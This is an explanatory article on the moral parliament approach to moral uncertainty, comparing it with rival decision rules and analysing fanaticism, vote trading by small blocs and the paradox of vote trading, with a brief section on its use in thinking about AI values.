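# The moral parliament and vote trading by minor values

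## Deciding when you do not know which moral theory is right

The moral parliament is a proposal for how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. A moral theory is any view that ranks actions as better or worse. Utilitarianism, for example, ranks them by how much welfare they produce, while an ethics of duty may forbid lying or killing whatever good would come of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) published an early sketch of the parliament. It is an imagined assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable you think the theory is, and you should do what the assembly decides. The parliament competes with some simpler rules, and its design is hard to understand without knowing where those rules go wrong.

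They all address the problem of moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces it with Alice, who has £20. She could eat out, or she could pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even knowing this, Alice may be unsure whether she has a duty to give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers. More research on malaria would not help her, because her doubt is about morality.

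Your credence in a theory is the probability you give to its being true. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a given theory. Philosophers express choiceworthiness as a number when the theory is definite enough. An option can score well on one theory and very badly on another.

The philosophers Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold, with minor differences, that what you ought to do depends on the true morality and your evidence about ordinary facts, not on your doubts about morality. Many others find this hard to accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Nobody can check which morality is true, and a person who does what she believes is right seems to deserve some credit even when she is mistaken.

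### Three rules and a plate of meat

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give a case that shows how the rules differ. You have 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as wrong as cannibalism. You like vegetarian food and only very slightly prefer the taste of meat. Suppose that eating meat gains 1 point for taste if it is fine, and loses 1,000 points if it is as wrong as cannibalism. The numbers are invented, but any small gain paired with a much larger loss would illustrate the same point.

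| | Meat is fine (60%) | Meat is like cannibalism (40%) | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the meat | 1 | −1,000 | −399.4 |
| Eat vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rule is to follow your favourite theory, meaning the one in which you have the most credence. Here, that theory says eating meat is fine, so you eat the meat. The other 40% of your credence doesn't affect the decision, and it still wouldn't if the possible wrong were ten times worse.

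Another rule is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. For each option, you add up your credence in the theories that permit it, then choose the option with the highest total. The result for meat depends on what "permissible" means. MacAskill and colleagues generally count an option as permissible only if no available option is more choiceworthy. If the taste of meat counts as a small reason in its favour, meat is then the only permissible choice on the first view, and it wins by 60% to 40%. In everyday speech, "permissible" means "not wrong". Choosing vegetables is not wrong on either view, so vegetables win by 100% to 60%. That verdict seems sensible, but the rule ignores how serious the possible wrong is. It would give the same result if eating meat were only as bad as telling a white lie on the second view.

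The third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does take the size of the wrong into account. You multiply each theory's score for an option by your credence in that theory, add up the results and pick the option with the highest sum:

expected choiceworthiness of A = (credence in T1 × T1's score for A) + (credence in T2 × T2's score for A) + …

This gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −399.4 for the meat and 0 for the vegetables. With these credences, the meat scores higher only if the possible wrong is less than 1.5 times as large as the pleasure of the taste.

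The three rules can also give three different answers to one question. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates counts too, 10% that clams count as well, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Under her favourite theory, she should choose the pie, because she would enjoy it most. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. The curry probably has the highest expected choiceworthiness, because the other dishes are seriously wrong under the theories that count against them, while Kira's enjoyment of one dinner matters little.

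Ignoring stakes also rules out hedging. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan must choose a medicine and is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both. Most people would tell her to take the third, but neither of the simpler rules can select it, because no theory ranks it first.

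### Counting theories

Another weakness of the favourite-theory rule is that its verdict can depend on how theories are counted, even when the person's moral outlook stays the same. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people should do what is best for themselves. If this person finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite. Under the rule, the person must then do as egoism recommends even when the act is wrong according to all ten varieties of utilitarianism, and so must do something they are 90% sure is wrong.

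Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two views as versions of one theory only if you are certain that you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This test is clear, but it divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues object with the example of Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more than benefits to others, but unsure how much more. She gives each of 98 versions of that view 1% credence. Utilitarianism, at 2%, is then her favourite theory, and under the rule she must follow it even when all 98 versions imply that she should not.

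Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that anyone who finds Tracy's result absurd may be relying on the most-likely-permissible rule, which can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Or they may think that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a correct way of counting and the favourite-theory rule can adopt it. This is a fair reply, but the rule still lacks a usable method until somebody says what the correct way of counting is.

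### Whether scores from different theories can be compared

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the counting problem, since splitting a theory with 90% credence into ten versions with 9% each leaves the total unchanged. But it requires a common unit for all the theories, and it is not obvious that one exists.

In an example adapted from Gustafsson, you have 55% credence in one theory and 45% in another. A bold option scores 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a cautious option scores 4 on both. The weighted averages are 3.2 for the bold option and 4 for the cautious one, so the cautious option wins. Multiplying every score on the first theory by ten only changes its unit, like switching from metres to decimetres. The theory still ranks the options the same way, and the gaps between them keep the same proportions. But the averages become 27.95 for the bold option and 23.8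 for the cautious one, so the bold option now wins. The 1 and the −1,000 in the meat table have the same problem, because neither moral view includes a way to compare its unit with the other's.

Even closely related theories are hard to put on a common scale. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism by the mean. In a population of eight billion, a gain of one unit for each person adds eight billion to the total and one to the average. If you treat a unit of average welfare as equal to a unit of total welfare, the average view will have almost no influence on most decisions. Gustafsson regards any other exchange rate as arbitrary.

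Philosophers have proposed several ways to put moral theories on a common scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews their drawbacks. Where two theories overlap, for instance in valuing welfare, you can use what they share as the unit, but utilitarianism and Kant's ethics share too little for that. Ted Lockhart suggested treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large for every theory. The exchange rate between theories then changes from one choice to the next, and you can end up making a series of decisions that every theory you believe in ranks below another available series. A later proposal gives each theory's scores the same variance across all possible options, but this requires weighting infinitely many options, and there may be no principled way to do that. MacAskill and colleagues argue that theories often can be meaningfully compared,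 and that a variance-based method can be used when they cannot.

Defenders of the favourite-theory rule could answer the objection that it ignores stakes by denying that stakes can be compared across theories. Gustafsson gave up the rule because of a case that needs no such comparison. Suppose you split your credence evenly between two theories, and you know that a forthcoming paper will raise your credence in one of them to 55%, but not which one. You will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that gained and 1 on the other, and a cautious option worth 4 on both. If you follow your favourite theory, you will take the bold option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 55% chance that the paper supports it and you score 5, and a 45% chance that you score 1. The average is 3.2, whereas the cautious option would have given you 4. The figures are the same if the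 second theory is true, so the rule leads you to a plan that is worse according to both theories. Gustafsson finds the same fault in the most-likely-permissible rule and in equalising variance, so doing without comparisons has drawbacks too.

### Fanaticism

Even if the comparison problem has a solution, maximising expected choiceworthiness still faces the charge of fanaticism, which means letting a theory with tiny credence determine a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

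Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She reads that about 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, more than a billion for every human (they put the difference at 11 to 12 orders of magnitude, but it is nearer nine, which does not affect the argument). Suppose her credence in insect sentience is one in a million, and a sentient insect would matter as much as a person. The expected number of sentient insects is then ten trillion, over a thousand times the human population. So although Heiyau is still almost sure that the work is worthless, she devotes almost all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering.

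Heiyau's doubt is partly about what insects feel, which is a factual question. Newberry and Ord give a purely moral version, in which a theory holds that killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Even if you had very little credence in this theory, you might have to think hard before crossing a lawn, because you could kill insects by stepping on them.

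Infinite stakes make matters worse. MacAskill and colleagues consider Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means a score of minus infinity, the rule forbids the lie because of that 1%, and ten people die. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save them is absolutely wrong. Then both options score minus infinity and the rule gives no answer. The book's main reply is that ordinary decisions under uncertainty raise the same difficulty, since anyone might give a small probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. This shows that the problem is not unique to moral uncertainty, but it does not help Heiyau.

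Fanaticism may not be a fault. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave that question open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simple argument in its favor. Suppose you can either give a benefit to one person picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of gaining either way, and gains more under the second option, so the second is better for each of them. But choosing it means giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a huge one, and the argument works just as well with a billion people or a trillion. By itself, the argument supports only a mild form of fanaticism, and there are arguments on the other side. A thoroughgoing fanatic must regard some gambles as better than every one of their possible outcomes, and will sometimes accept a loss to avoid learning something. Ignoring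 small probabilities also has a problem, because small risks taken repeatedly add up to large ones.

The insect case is therefore weaker evidence against maximising expected choiceworthiness than it first appears, because it resembles the meat case, where a less probable theory with more at stake also prevails and most people are content with that result. The parliament ties a theory's influence to its credence alone, which is meant to give weight to a theory with 40% credence without letting one with a one-in-a-million credence dominate.

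### Why the model reached AI

People thinking about AI have used the moral parliament for two purposes. The first is to handle uncertainty about which moral theory is right. The people who build an AI system that makes moral decisions have this uncertainty, and the system may act on a mistaken theory faster and more widely than any person could. The AI Safety Book's *What is moral uncertainty?* recommends that such systems represent moral uncertainty so that they do not act on overconfidence. It suggests that, compared with values written in by hand, a parliament could adapt as values change and would encourage compromise. The second purpose, which does not involve uncertainty, is to model how a mind with several values of unequal strength decides what to do when they conflict. Here the delegates represent strength of motivation instead of credence. Researchers can then ask how much a minor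 value obtains, and so whether an AI that cared about humans only slightly might still treat them well.

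## How the parliament works

Nick Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He described it informally in a blog post on 1 January 2009. Newberry and Ord gave the first formal account in 2021, in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In his post, Bostrom wrote that he and Ord had arguments against a few other solutions and some tricks that worked in special cases. Beyond that, the best they had was "a kind of metaphor", which they did not think was exactly correct. He also called it "a bit under-determined", meaning that the description leaves open what the parliament would decide in many cases. A LessWrong discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reproduces a follow-up comment in which he named some of the gaps. The model had no rule for setting the agenda, and he wanted to stop delegates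 from blackmailing one another but had not fully specified what that would rule out. Still, he thought people knew enough about real parliaments to draw some conclusions, such as that a view with more delegates will tend to have more influence.

Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of methods, because different voting rules would give different versions of it. They tentatively recommend one of these versions.

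### From credences to a decision

You begin by assigning delegates to each moral theory in proportion to your credence in it. In a parliament of 100, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point. If your credences include fractions of a percent, you can imagine a larger parliament, such as one with 1,000 delegates, where a theory with a credence of one in a thousand gets one delegate.

Next you set the motion, which is a question and the available options. Newberry and Ord take the options as given, as the rival rules do. They advise using the parliament for decisions with real moral stakes and fairly clear options. A motion can be as narrow as tonight's dinner or as broad as every choice you will ever make, and its breadth affects how much room the delegates have to compromise.

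Each delegate then negotiates for the best result according to the theory she represents. She can promise her vote on one motion in return for votes on another, propose an option nobody had listed, or join other delegates in backing a compromise they all find acceptable.

When the talks end, each delegate casts one vote on each motion, and you do whatever gets the most votes. The delegates have a false belief about how the winner is chosen, and the model depends on that belief.

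### The imagined lottery

The delegates believe the parliament uses proportional chances voting. Under this rule, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so an option with 30 of 100 votes has a 30% chance.

The lottery is meant to give small blocs something to bargain with. If the option with the most votes always won, a bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 could win every motion and would have no reason to listen to the other 49. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) points out the same problem in real legislatures, where a party with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision. In a lottery, a single delegate out of 100 can move one percentage point of probability from one option to another. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, because each vote it wins over reduces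 the chance of an outcome it dislikes.

If you ran the lottery for real, an option with 2% of the votes would win one time in fifty, and you would then have to do something that almost every delegate had voted against. Bostrom therefore proposed an imagined lottery, in which the delegates bargain and vote as if chance would decide the result, but you always take the option with the most votes. This removes the artificial 50% threshold that would otherwise give a majority bloc absolute power, and it avoids the drawbacks of acting at random. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never do.

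Because the lottery never takes place, it helps a small bloc only by making other delegates willing to trade. When there is nothing to trade, the largest bloc decides the outcome. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave an example with a single decision and two options. One theory implies that A is vastly worse than B, and another, in which you have slightly more credence, implies that A is a tiny bit better. The delegates have no other motion to trade on and no third option to propose, so A wins. A real lottery would have given B almost an even chance. The participant thought A was clearly the wrong result and wanted the model to account for how strongly the delegates felt. Another participant suggested that the delegates should negotiate before learning which decisions they would face.

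### Why the delegates talk before they vote

Proportional chances voting resembles an older rule called random dictator, which picks one voter by lot and lets that person decide. If all the delegates voted for their own favourite option, each option would have the same chance of winning under both rules. Newberry and Ord avoid the older name because their delegates bargain before voting. The delegate whose ballot is drawn may have voted for a compromise that was nobody's first choice, so "dictator" describes that delegate poorly.

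Without the bargaining stage, compromises tend to fail even when everyone would gain from them. Heitzig and Simmons consider a group with three factions. Each faction has a favourite option that the other two dislike, but all three like a compromise option almost as much as their favourites. If one faction has a majority and everyone votes strategically, then under virtually every existing voting method either the majority's favourite wins for certain or each favourite wins with a probability proportional to the size of its faction, so the compromise has no chance. In a lottery, voters who switch to the compromise on their own give up some of their favourite's chance of winning and get nothing in return.

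Voters can avoid this trap if they can make their support conditional. In one of the methods that Heitzig and Simmons propose, giving an option a rating of 13 means "I approve of this if fewer than 13% of voters do not". No voter has to support a compromise alone, and a compromise with enough conditional support is certain to win. In the moral parliament, delegates can achieve the same thing by making promises to each other.

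The problem also arises when theories control money instead of votes. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who wants to give away her savings. Half her credence is in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and half is in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is gravely wrong. She could fund a fertility programme that would lead to two more births, or a contraception programme that would lead to two fewer pregnancies.

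Each theory has an imaginary representative who controls half the money. Whatever the other does, the utilitarian does best by funding fertility and the anti-natalist does best by funding contraception. The two gifts cancel out, although both representatives would rather buy bed nets against malaria than achieve nothing. Knowing each other's preferences does not help them, because each would still do better by defecting. If they can make a binding agreement, they will spend all the money on bed nets, which is what Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should do.

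### A person who is 10% utilitarian

Bostrom's example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. He expected this person's parliament to choose mostly what was best for the person, but to make some concessions on issues especially important to utilitarianism. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, and otherwise live completely selfishly.

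Someone who followed their favourite theory would give nothing, while someone who maximised expected choiceworthiness might have to give away almost everything, if the common scale allowed the welfare of all future people to outweigh one person's comfort. The parliament would choose an amount in between. Bostrom thought this was wise because it avoids the extremism of letting one theory dictate everything you do. It also leaves room for unusual and ambitious projects, as long as they don't interfere too much with what the other major theories consider central.

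He did not say how large the donation would be, or derive it from the votes. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked why the utilitarian delegates should win a donation instead of some other concession, such as the person helping old ladies across the road but giving nothing to charity. A utilitarian would much prefer the donation, but a ranking of the options does not show how strong that preference is. The participant argued that if the delegates had only rankings, anyone could change the result by adding options that were almost the same as existing ones, such as donating 39.9% of income instead of 40%. The delegates therefore need to know how strongly their theory favours one package over another. A small bloc can then work out which votes to give up, and when those votes are enough to trade for the issue it cares about most.

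### Kira's parliament

Newberry and Ord also apply the parliament to Kira's dinner, where the three rival rules disagree. Her credences divide the 100 delegates into four blocs. The three utilitarian blocs accept only the dish with the best overall results, so they may count a dish as impermissible just because Kira would enjoy it a little less than another.

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
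|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Vertebrates' welfare counts too | 30 | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| All animals' welfare counts | 10 | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Before any deals, the pie has 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 10, while the 20 delegates who oppose only pork could vote for either of the other dishes. The delegates believe the lottery will decide the outcome, so they think the pie has a 40% chance of winning. The 60 who strongly object to the pie therefore have a reason to bargain for its votes. The ten delegates who represent all animals also strongly object to the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few rank it first. Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament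 would most plausibly choose the curry.

Of the three rival rules, only maximising expected choiceworthiness is likely to agree. The other two select the pie and the linguine.

The parliament's verdict is a judgement about how the talks would go. Nobody has calculated it, and Newberry and Ord say that the example lacks the detail for a formal answer. There is also a reason to doubt their reading. The 40 delegates for human welfare rank the curry last because Kira would enjoy it least, so if dinner is the only motion, they have no reason to vote for it. The linguine might then be the easier compromise, because it is their second choice and 50 other delegates find it permissible.

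The curry is more likely to win if the parliament is also deciding other issues. One slightly less enjoyable dinner matters very little to the human-welfare delegates, so they could concede the dinner vote in return for votes on something more important to them.

### The case for the model

Newberry and Ord's main argument is that the parliament handles the problems that trouble its rivals. For example, it does not matter how you count theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism has 90 utilitarian delegates out of 100, whether they form one party or ten parties of nine, as long as all the varieties of utilitarianism agree about the motion.

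The parliament also needs no common scale across theories, because each delegate compares only her own theory's stakes on different issues. Changing a theory's unit can reverse the result of a weighted average, but in the parliament it changes neither the theory's number of delegates nor how much they care about one issue relative to another.

Some theories may be unable to provide even this. Kant's ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the moral law and those that violate it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it does not count murdering an innocent person as ten times as wrong as lying. A Kantian delegate would know which acts to oppose, but might have no way to decide how many votes to give up to prevent one of them.

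The number of delegates also limits how much influence a theory can gain from assigning enormous stakes. If you have one-in-a-million credence that killing an insect is as bad as killing a human, that theory has one delegate in a parliament of a million. She has one vote on each motion, however many situations she considers emergencies, and she can use it to bargain for the cases she considers worst. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this protection against fanaticism has a drawback, because the parliament's preferences can be cyclic. For example, it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

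They also suggest that the parliament may be easier to use than expected choiceworthiness, since you imagine a negotiation instead of calculating an average. That may well be easier, but two people with identical credences could imagine different negotiations and reach different decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no fact about what would happen if negotiations broke down.

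Software can make the process more definite, but someone still has to choose the rules. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* helps users divide money among charitable projects. Its delegates represent worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories. Users enter their credences and choose one of several procedures for reaching an allocation. Political theorists don't agree on which procedure is best. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the moral parliament might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

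### Why averaging tends to pick extremes

Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament fits our intuitions about compromise better than averaging does. Their diagram plots options by their scores on two moral theories, with the first theory on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal. Option A, at the top left, is excellent on the first theory and barely acceptable on the second. Option B, at the bottom right, has the reverse scores. Many people would prefer an option that is reasonably good on both theories to either A or B.

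When you maximise expected choiceworthiness, options with the same weighted average are equally good and lie on a straight line on the graph. Your credences and the exchange rate between the theories determine the line's slope. To find the best option, you slide a line with that slope inwards from the top right until it touches an option. It will often touch A or B first. An option below the straight line joining A and B can never be the best, and an option just above it is the best only for a narrow range of slopes.

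Some invented numbers make this easier to follow:

| Option | Score on the first theory | Score on the second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 |

Let *w* be the weight on the first theory, after allowing for credence and the exchange rate. The average is 1 + 9*w* for A and 10 − 9*w* for B. At least one of these is always 5.5 or more, so C, with an average of 5, can never win. D wins only if *w* is between about 44% and 56%. A better compromise would win over a wider range of weights. An option that scored 8 on both theories would win between about 22% and 78%, so averaging has trouble selecting a compromise only when it is less attractive.

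The parliament can choose D in cases where averaging does not. Suppose you have 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and a point is worth the same on both. Averaging selects A, which scores 6.4 against 6 for D. In the parliament, A starts with 60 votes and B with 40. The delegates believe in the lottery, so those for the first theory expect an average score of 6.4, and those for the second expect 4.6. Now suppose that 40 delegates from each side agree to switch to D, which leaves A with 20 votes. The expected scores become

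first theory: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8

second theory: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5

Both sides expect to gain, so they have a reason to make the deal. D then has 80 votes, and you choose it.

The same reasoning counts against part of Newberry and Ord's argument. They think it is an advantage that some versions of the parliament could choose options below the line, such as C. Suppose your credence is evenly split and the delegates judge a lottery by its average score. A lottery between A and B gives each side an expected 5.5, so both would prefer it to C, which gives them only 5. Changing the credences does not help, because no exchange of votes that moves support to C can benefit both sides. Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord recommend, the delegates would probably choose C only if they disliked risk enough to accept a lower average score in return for certainty.

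## When a small bloc can buy the issue it cares about most

In the last example, both sides had dozens of votes to move towards a compromise. A bloc of ten has much less to offer on any single motion. Bostrom claimed that such a bloc can still get its way on an issue it thinks extremely important by trading away its votes on issues it cares about less. Political scientists call this logrolling.

### Ten delegates and ninety

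Suppose a parliament of 100 delegates has to settle two issues, human safety and what to do with everything else. Ten delegates, bloc H, care mostly about human safety. The other ninety, bloc M, care mostly about everything else, and they want the opposite of what H wants on both issues. A bloc scores its full stake on an issue if it gets its way and nothing if it doesn't.

| | Stake in human safety | Stake in everything else |
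|---|---|---|
| H (10 delegates) | 100 | 1 |
| M (90 delegates) | 1 | 100 |

The delegates believe in the imagined lottery, so without a deal H expects to win each issue with a probability of 10%, and M with a probability of 90%:

H: 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1

M: 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.9

If M votes with H on human safety and H votes with M on everything else, each bloc is certain to win the issue it cares about most. Both then score 100, a gain of 89.9 points for H and 9.1 for M.

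M gains from the deal only by its delegates' estimate. They agree to it because they think they have a 10% chance of losing an issue worth 100 to them. In the real count, M would win both issues without a deal and score 101, so the deal lowers its score by one point.

### What a trade needs

A trade needs at least two issues, and the blocs must rank them differently. If H and M both cared a hundred times as much about safety as about everything else, no exchange rate between safety votes and other votes would leave both better off.

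Another bloc must also need the small bloc's votes. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example with 100 citizens and three proposals. Group A's 55 members want all three to pass and value them at 3, 2 and 1. Group B's 45 members want all three to fail and value that at 1, 2 and 3. Under ordinary majority rule, A wins every vote and so has no reason to trade, and this would hold for any number of such proposals.

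With the imagined lottery, both sides gain from a deal. Without a deal, A would expect 55% of its 6 points, or 3.3, and B would expect 2.7. If B conceded the first proposal, A conceded the third and they left the second to the lottery, A would expect 4.1 and B 3.9.

Finally, the delegates must keep their promises. In the two-issue example, if H votes as agreed and M does not, M expects 100.9 points and H expects 10. If only H cheats, H expects 100.1 and M expects 90. Each bloc does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, H expects 10.1 and M expects 90.9, as they did before the trade. Jane's two representatives faced the same problem with her savings.

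Real voters partly escape it through reciprocity. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews laboratory studies by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, in which people voted on a series of issues and could see how the others had voted. Some supported issues they disliked, expecting others to return the favour. But the groups approved early issues more often than later ones, so people who had to wait for the favour to be returned were at a disadvantage. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested treating all the votes as simultaneous, partly because delegates would otherwise have a reason to bargain over the order of the votes.

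### How little the majority must care

The two-issue example gives a general condition. Let *w* be H's weight, so M's weight is 1 − *w*. Let *c* be M's stake in H's favourite issue and *B* its stake in the other one. Without a deal, M expects

(1 − *w*) × (*c* + *B*)

In a full trade, M gives up the first issue and is certain of the second, so it gets *B*. M accepts only if *B* is larger than what it would expect without a deal. Rearranging gives

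*c*/*B* < *w*/(1 − *w*)

With ten delegates out of 100, the right-hand side is one ninth. M's stakes are 1 and 100, so the left-hand side is one hundredth and M accepts. The condition can also be written as *c*/(*c* + *B*) < *w*, which means that H's issue must make up a smaller share of M's total stakes than H's share of the delegates. In the example, it makes up about 1%, and H has 10% of the delegates.

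The condition does not depend on H's stake in human safety. Raising that stake from 100 to a billion would make H more eager to trade, but it would not make H's votes more valuable to M. This is how the parliament resists fanaticism. It also means that a minor value's success depends mostly on how little the majority minds conceding the issue.

When the condition fails, H can still buy part of what it wants. H's votes on everything else are worth *wB* to M, because they remove a risk of size *w* of losing *B*. Every percentage point of probability that M gives up on human safety costs it 1% of *c*. H can therefore raise its chance by at most

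*wB*/*c*

Suppose M's stake in human safety is 50 instead of 1. M refuses the full trade, but H can raise its chance from 10% to as much as 30%, a gain of 0.1 × 100/50 = 0.2.

The delegates value that 30%, but it loses in the actual count. H needs 51 votes to carry the issue, so it has to buy 41 from M, and M will sell that many only if *c*/*B* is below 10/41, or about a quarter. This condition is easier to meet than the one for the full trade, which requires a ratio below one ninth. For very small blocs, needing only a bare majority roughly doubles the highest ratio at which they can win a concession.

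The next table shows how quickly a small bloc's purchasing power shrinks. The last column keeps M's stakes at 1 and 100.

| H's weight | For a full trade, M must care about the other issue more than | Most that H can add to its chance when M cares 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 9 times as much | 90 percentage points, a full trade |
| One in a million | About a million times as much | One in 10,000 |
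| One in a trillion | About a trillion times as much | One in 10 billion |

A value with a weight of one in a million can thus win outright only a concession that takes almost nothing from the majority, though the concession may still be worth a lot to the smaller value. If M stood to gain a trillion units of something from the other issue, H could win a concession that left M with nearly a million fewer. But if M cares only a hundred times as much about its own issue as about human safety, H ends up with about one vote in 10,000 on human safety and loses.

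These figures are the most H can get, and M may offer far less. In the original example, M could offer a single vote on human safety in return for all ten of H's votes on everything else. H would then expect 11 points, compared with 10.1 without a deal, and M would expect 100.89, compared with 100 from the full trade. Both sides do better with either deal than with none, so the agreement they reach depends on how well each side bargains.

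### When many minor values want something

A mind or a person may have many minor values, and the delegates for each may want a concession. Suppose ten small blocs have one delegate each, and the other ninety delegates belong to M. Each small bloc has its own pet issue, on which everyone else sides with M. All ten oppose M on the main issue. M's stake is 100 in the main issue and 1 in each pet issue.

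Without any deals, M expects 0.9 × 100 from the main issue and 10 × 0.99 from the pet issues, a total of 99.9. If it concedes every pet issue in return for all the votes on the main one, it gets 100. So M accepts, though it gains only a tenth of a point.

If the same 10% of the delegates is instead split among a hundred minor values, each has one delegate in a parliament of 1,000. M's stakes in each issue are unchanged. Conceding all of their pet issues would still leave M with 100, but without deals it now expects 90 + 100 × 0.999 = 189.9, so it refuses. Through a deal, each small bloc can raise its chance of winning its pet issue by at most ten percentage points.

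In both cases, the minor values together have 10 points' worth of votes to trade, and M will not give up more than that in total. Having many rivals does not in itself hurt a minor value, because each rival brings its own votes to trade for its own concession. A minor value is hurt when the number of requests that M minds granting grows faster than the combined weight behind them. The calculation also assumes that M minds the hundredth concession no more than the first. If M minded each concession more than the last, it would stop sooner.

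### Deals that harm bystanders

When there are only two blocs, any deal they both accept leaves each better off by its own estimate. With three or more, two blocs can make a deal that leaves a third worse off. Economists have argued for sixty years about whether vote trading does more good than harm.

The optimistic case comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which argued that voters in real life face many decisions and that disagreement about priorities naturally leads them to trade. Tullock claimed more precisely that trading prevents cyclic majority preferences and leads to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and Casella and Macé trace both claims through the later literature. The Condorcet winner is the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. When there are several issues, that option is a package of decisions.

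In 1967 R. E. Park showed that vote trading cannot help voters reach a Condorcet winner, a package of decisions that would beat every other package in a head-to-head majority vote. If voters judge each issue separately, reversing any decision that goes against the majority produces a package that most voters prefer. The only possible Condorcet winner is therefore the package in which the majority gets its way on every issue, and voters would have reached that without trading.

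Park's result counts against Tullock but not against the parliament. In the two-issue example, the Condorcet winner gives M both issues and H nothing. That makes it the wrong standard if the aim is to give minor values some influence, as Casella and Macé remark about minorities in general.

In 1973 William Riker and Steven Brams published a more troubling result, which they called the paradox of vote trading. They imagined three voters and six proposals. The table shows how much each voter gains or loses if each proposal passes.

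| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Two voters favour each proposal and one opposes it. Without trading all six pass, and each voter ends up with 2 points.

Voters 2 and 3 then trade votes. Voter 2 mildly favours X, which voter 3 strongly opposes, and voter 3 mildly favours Y, which voter 2 strongly opposes. Each agrees to vote against the proposal they mildly favour, so both proposals fail. Voters 2 and 3 gain 2 points each, but voter 1, who liked both proposals, loses 6. Voters 1 and 2 make the same kind of deal over W and Z, at voter 3's expense, and voters 1 and 3 do so over T and V, at voter 2's expense. All six proposals have then failed, and everyone has 0 points. Each voter gained 4 points from their own two deals but lost 6 from the deal between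 the other two.

The paradox remains under the imagined lottery. Suppose the three voters are equal blocs of delegates. Before trading, every proposal has two thirds of the votes, so each bloc expects two thirds of 2 points, or 1.33. After the three deals, every proposal has one third of the votes, and each bloc expects 0.67. Vote trading could therefore lead a moral parliament to a decision that is worse by every represented theory's standards than the one it would have reached without trading.

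The delegates could avoid this by all negotiating together, since all three blocs would gain from cancelling the deals. Alessandra Casella and Thomas Palfrey proved in 2019 that if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to an outcome that no alternative would improve for everyone. They did not prove that traders will follow that sequence. Whether bargaining settles at all is a separate question.

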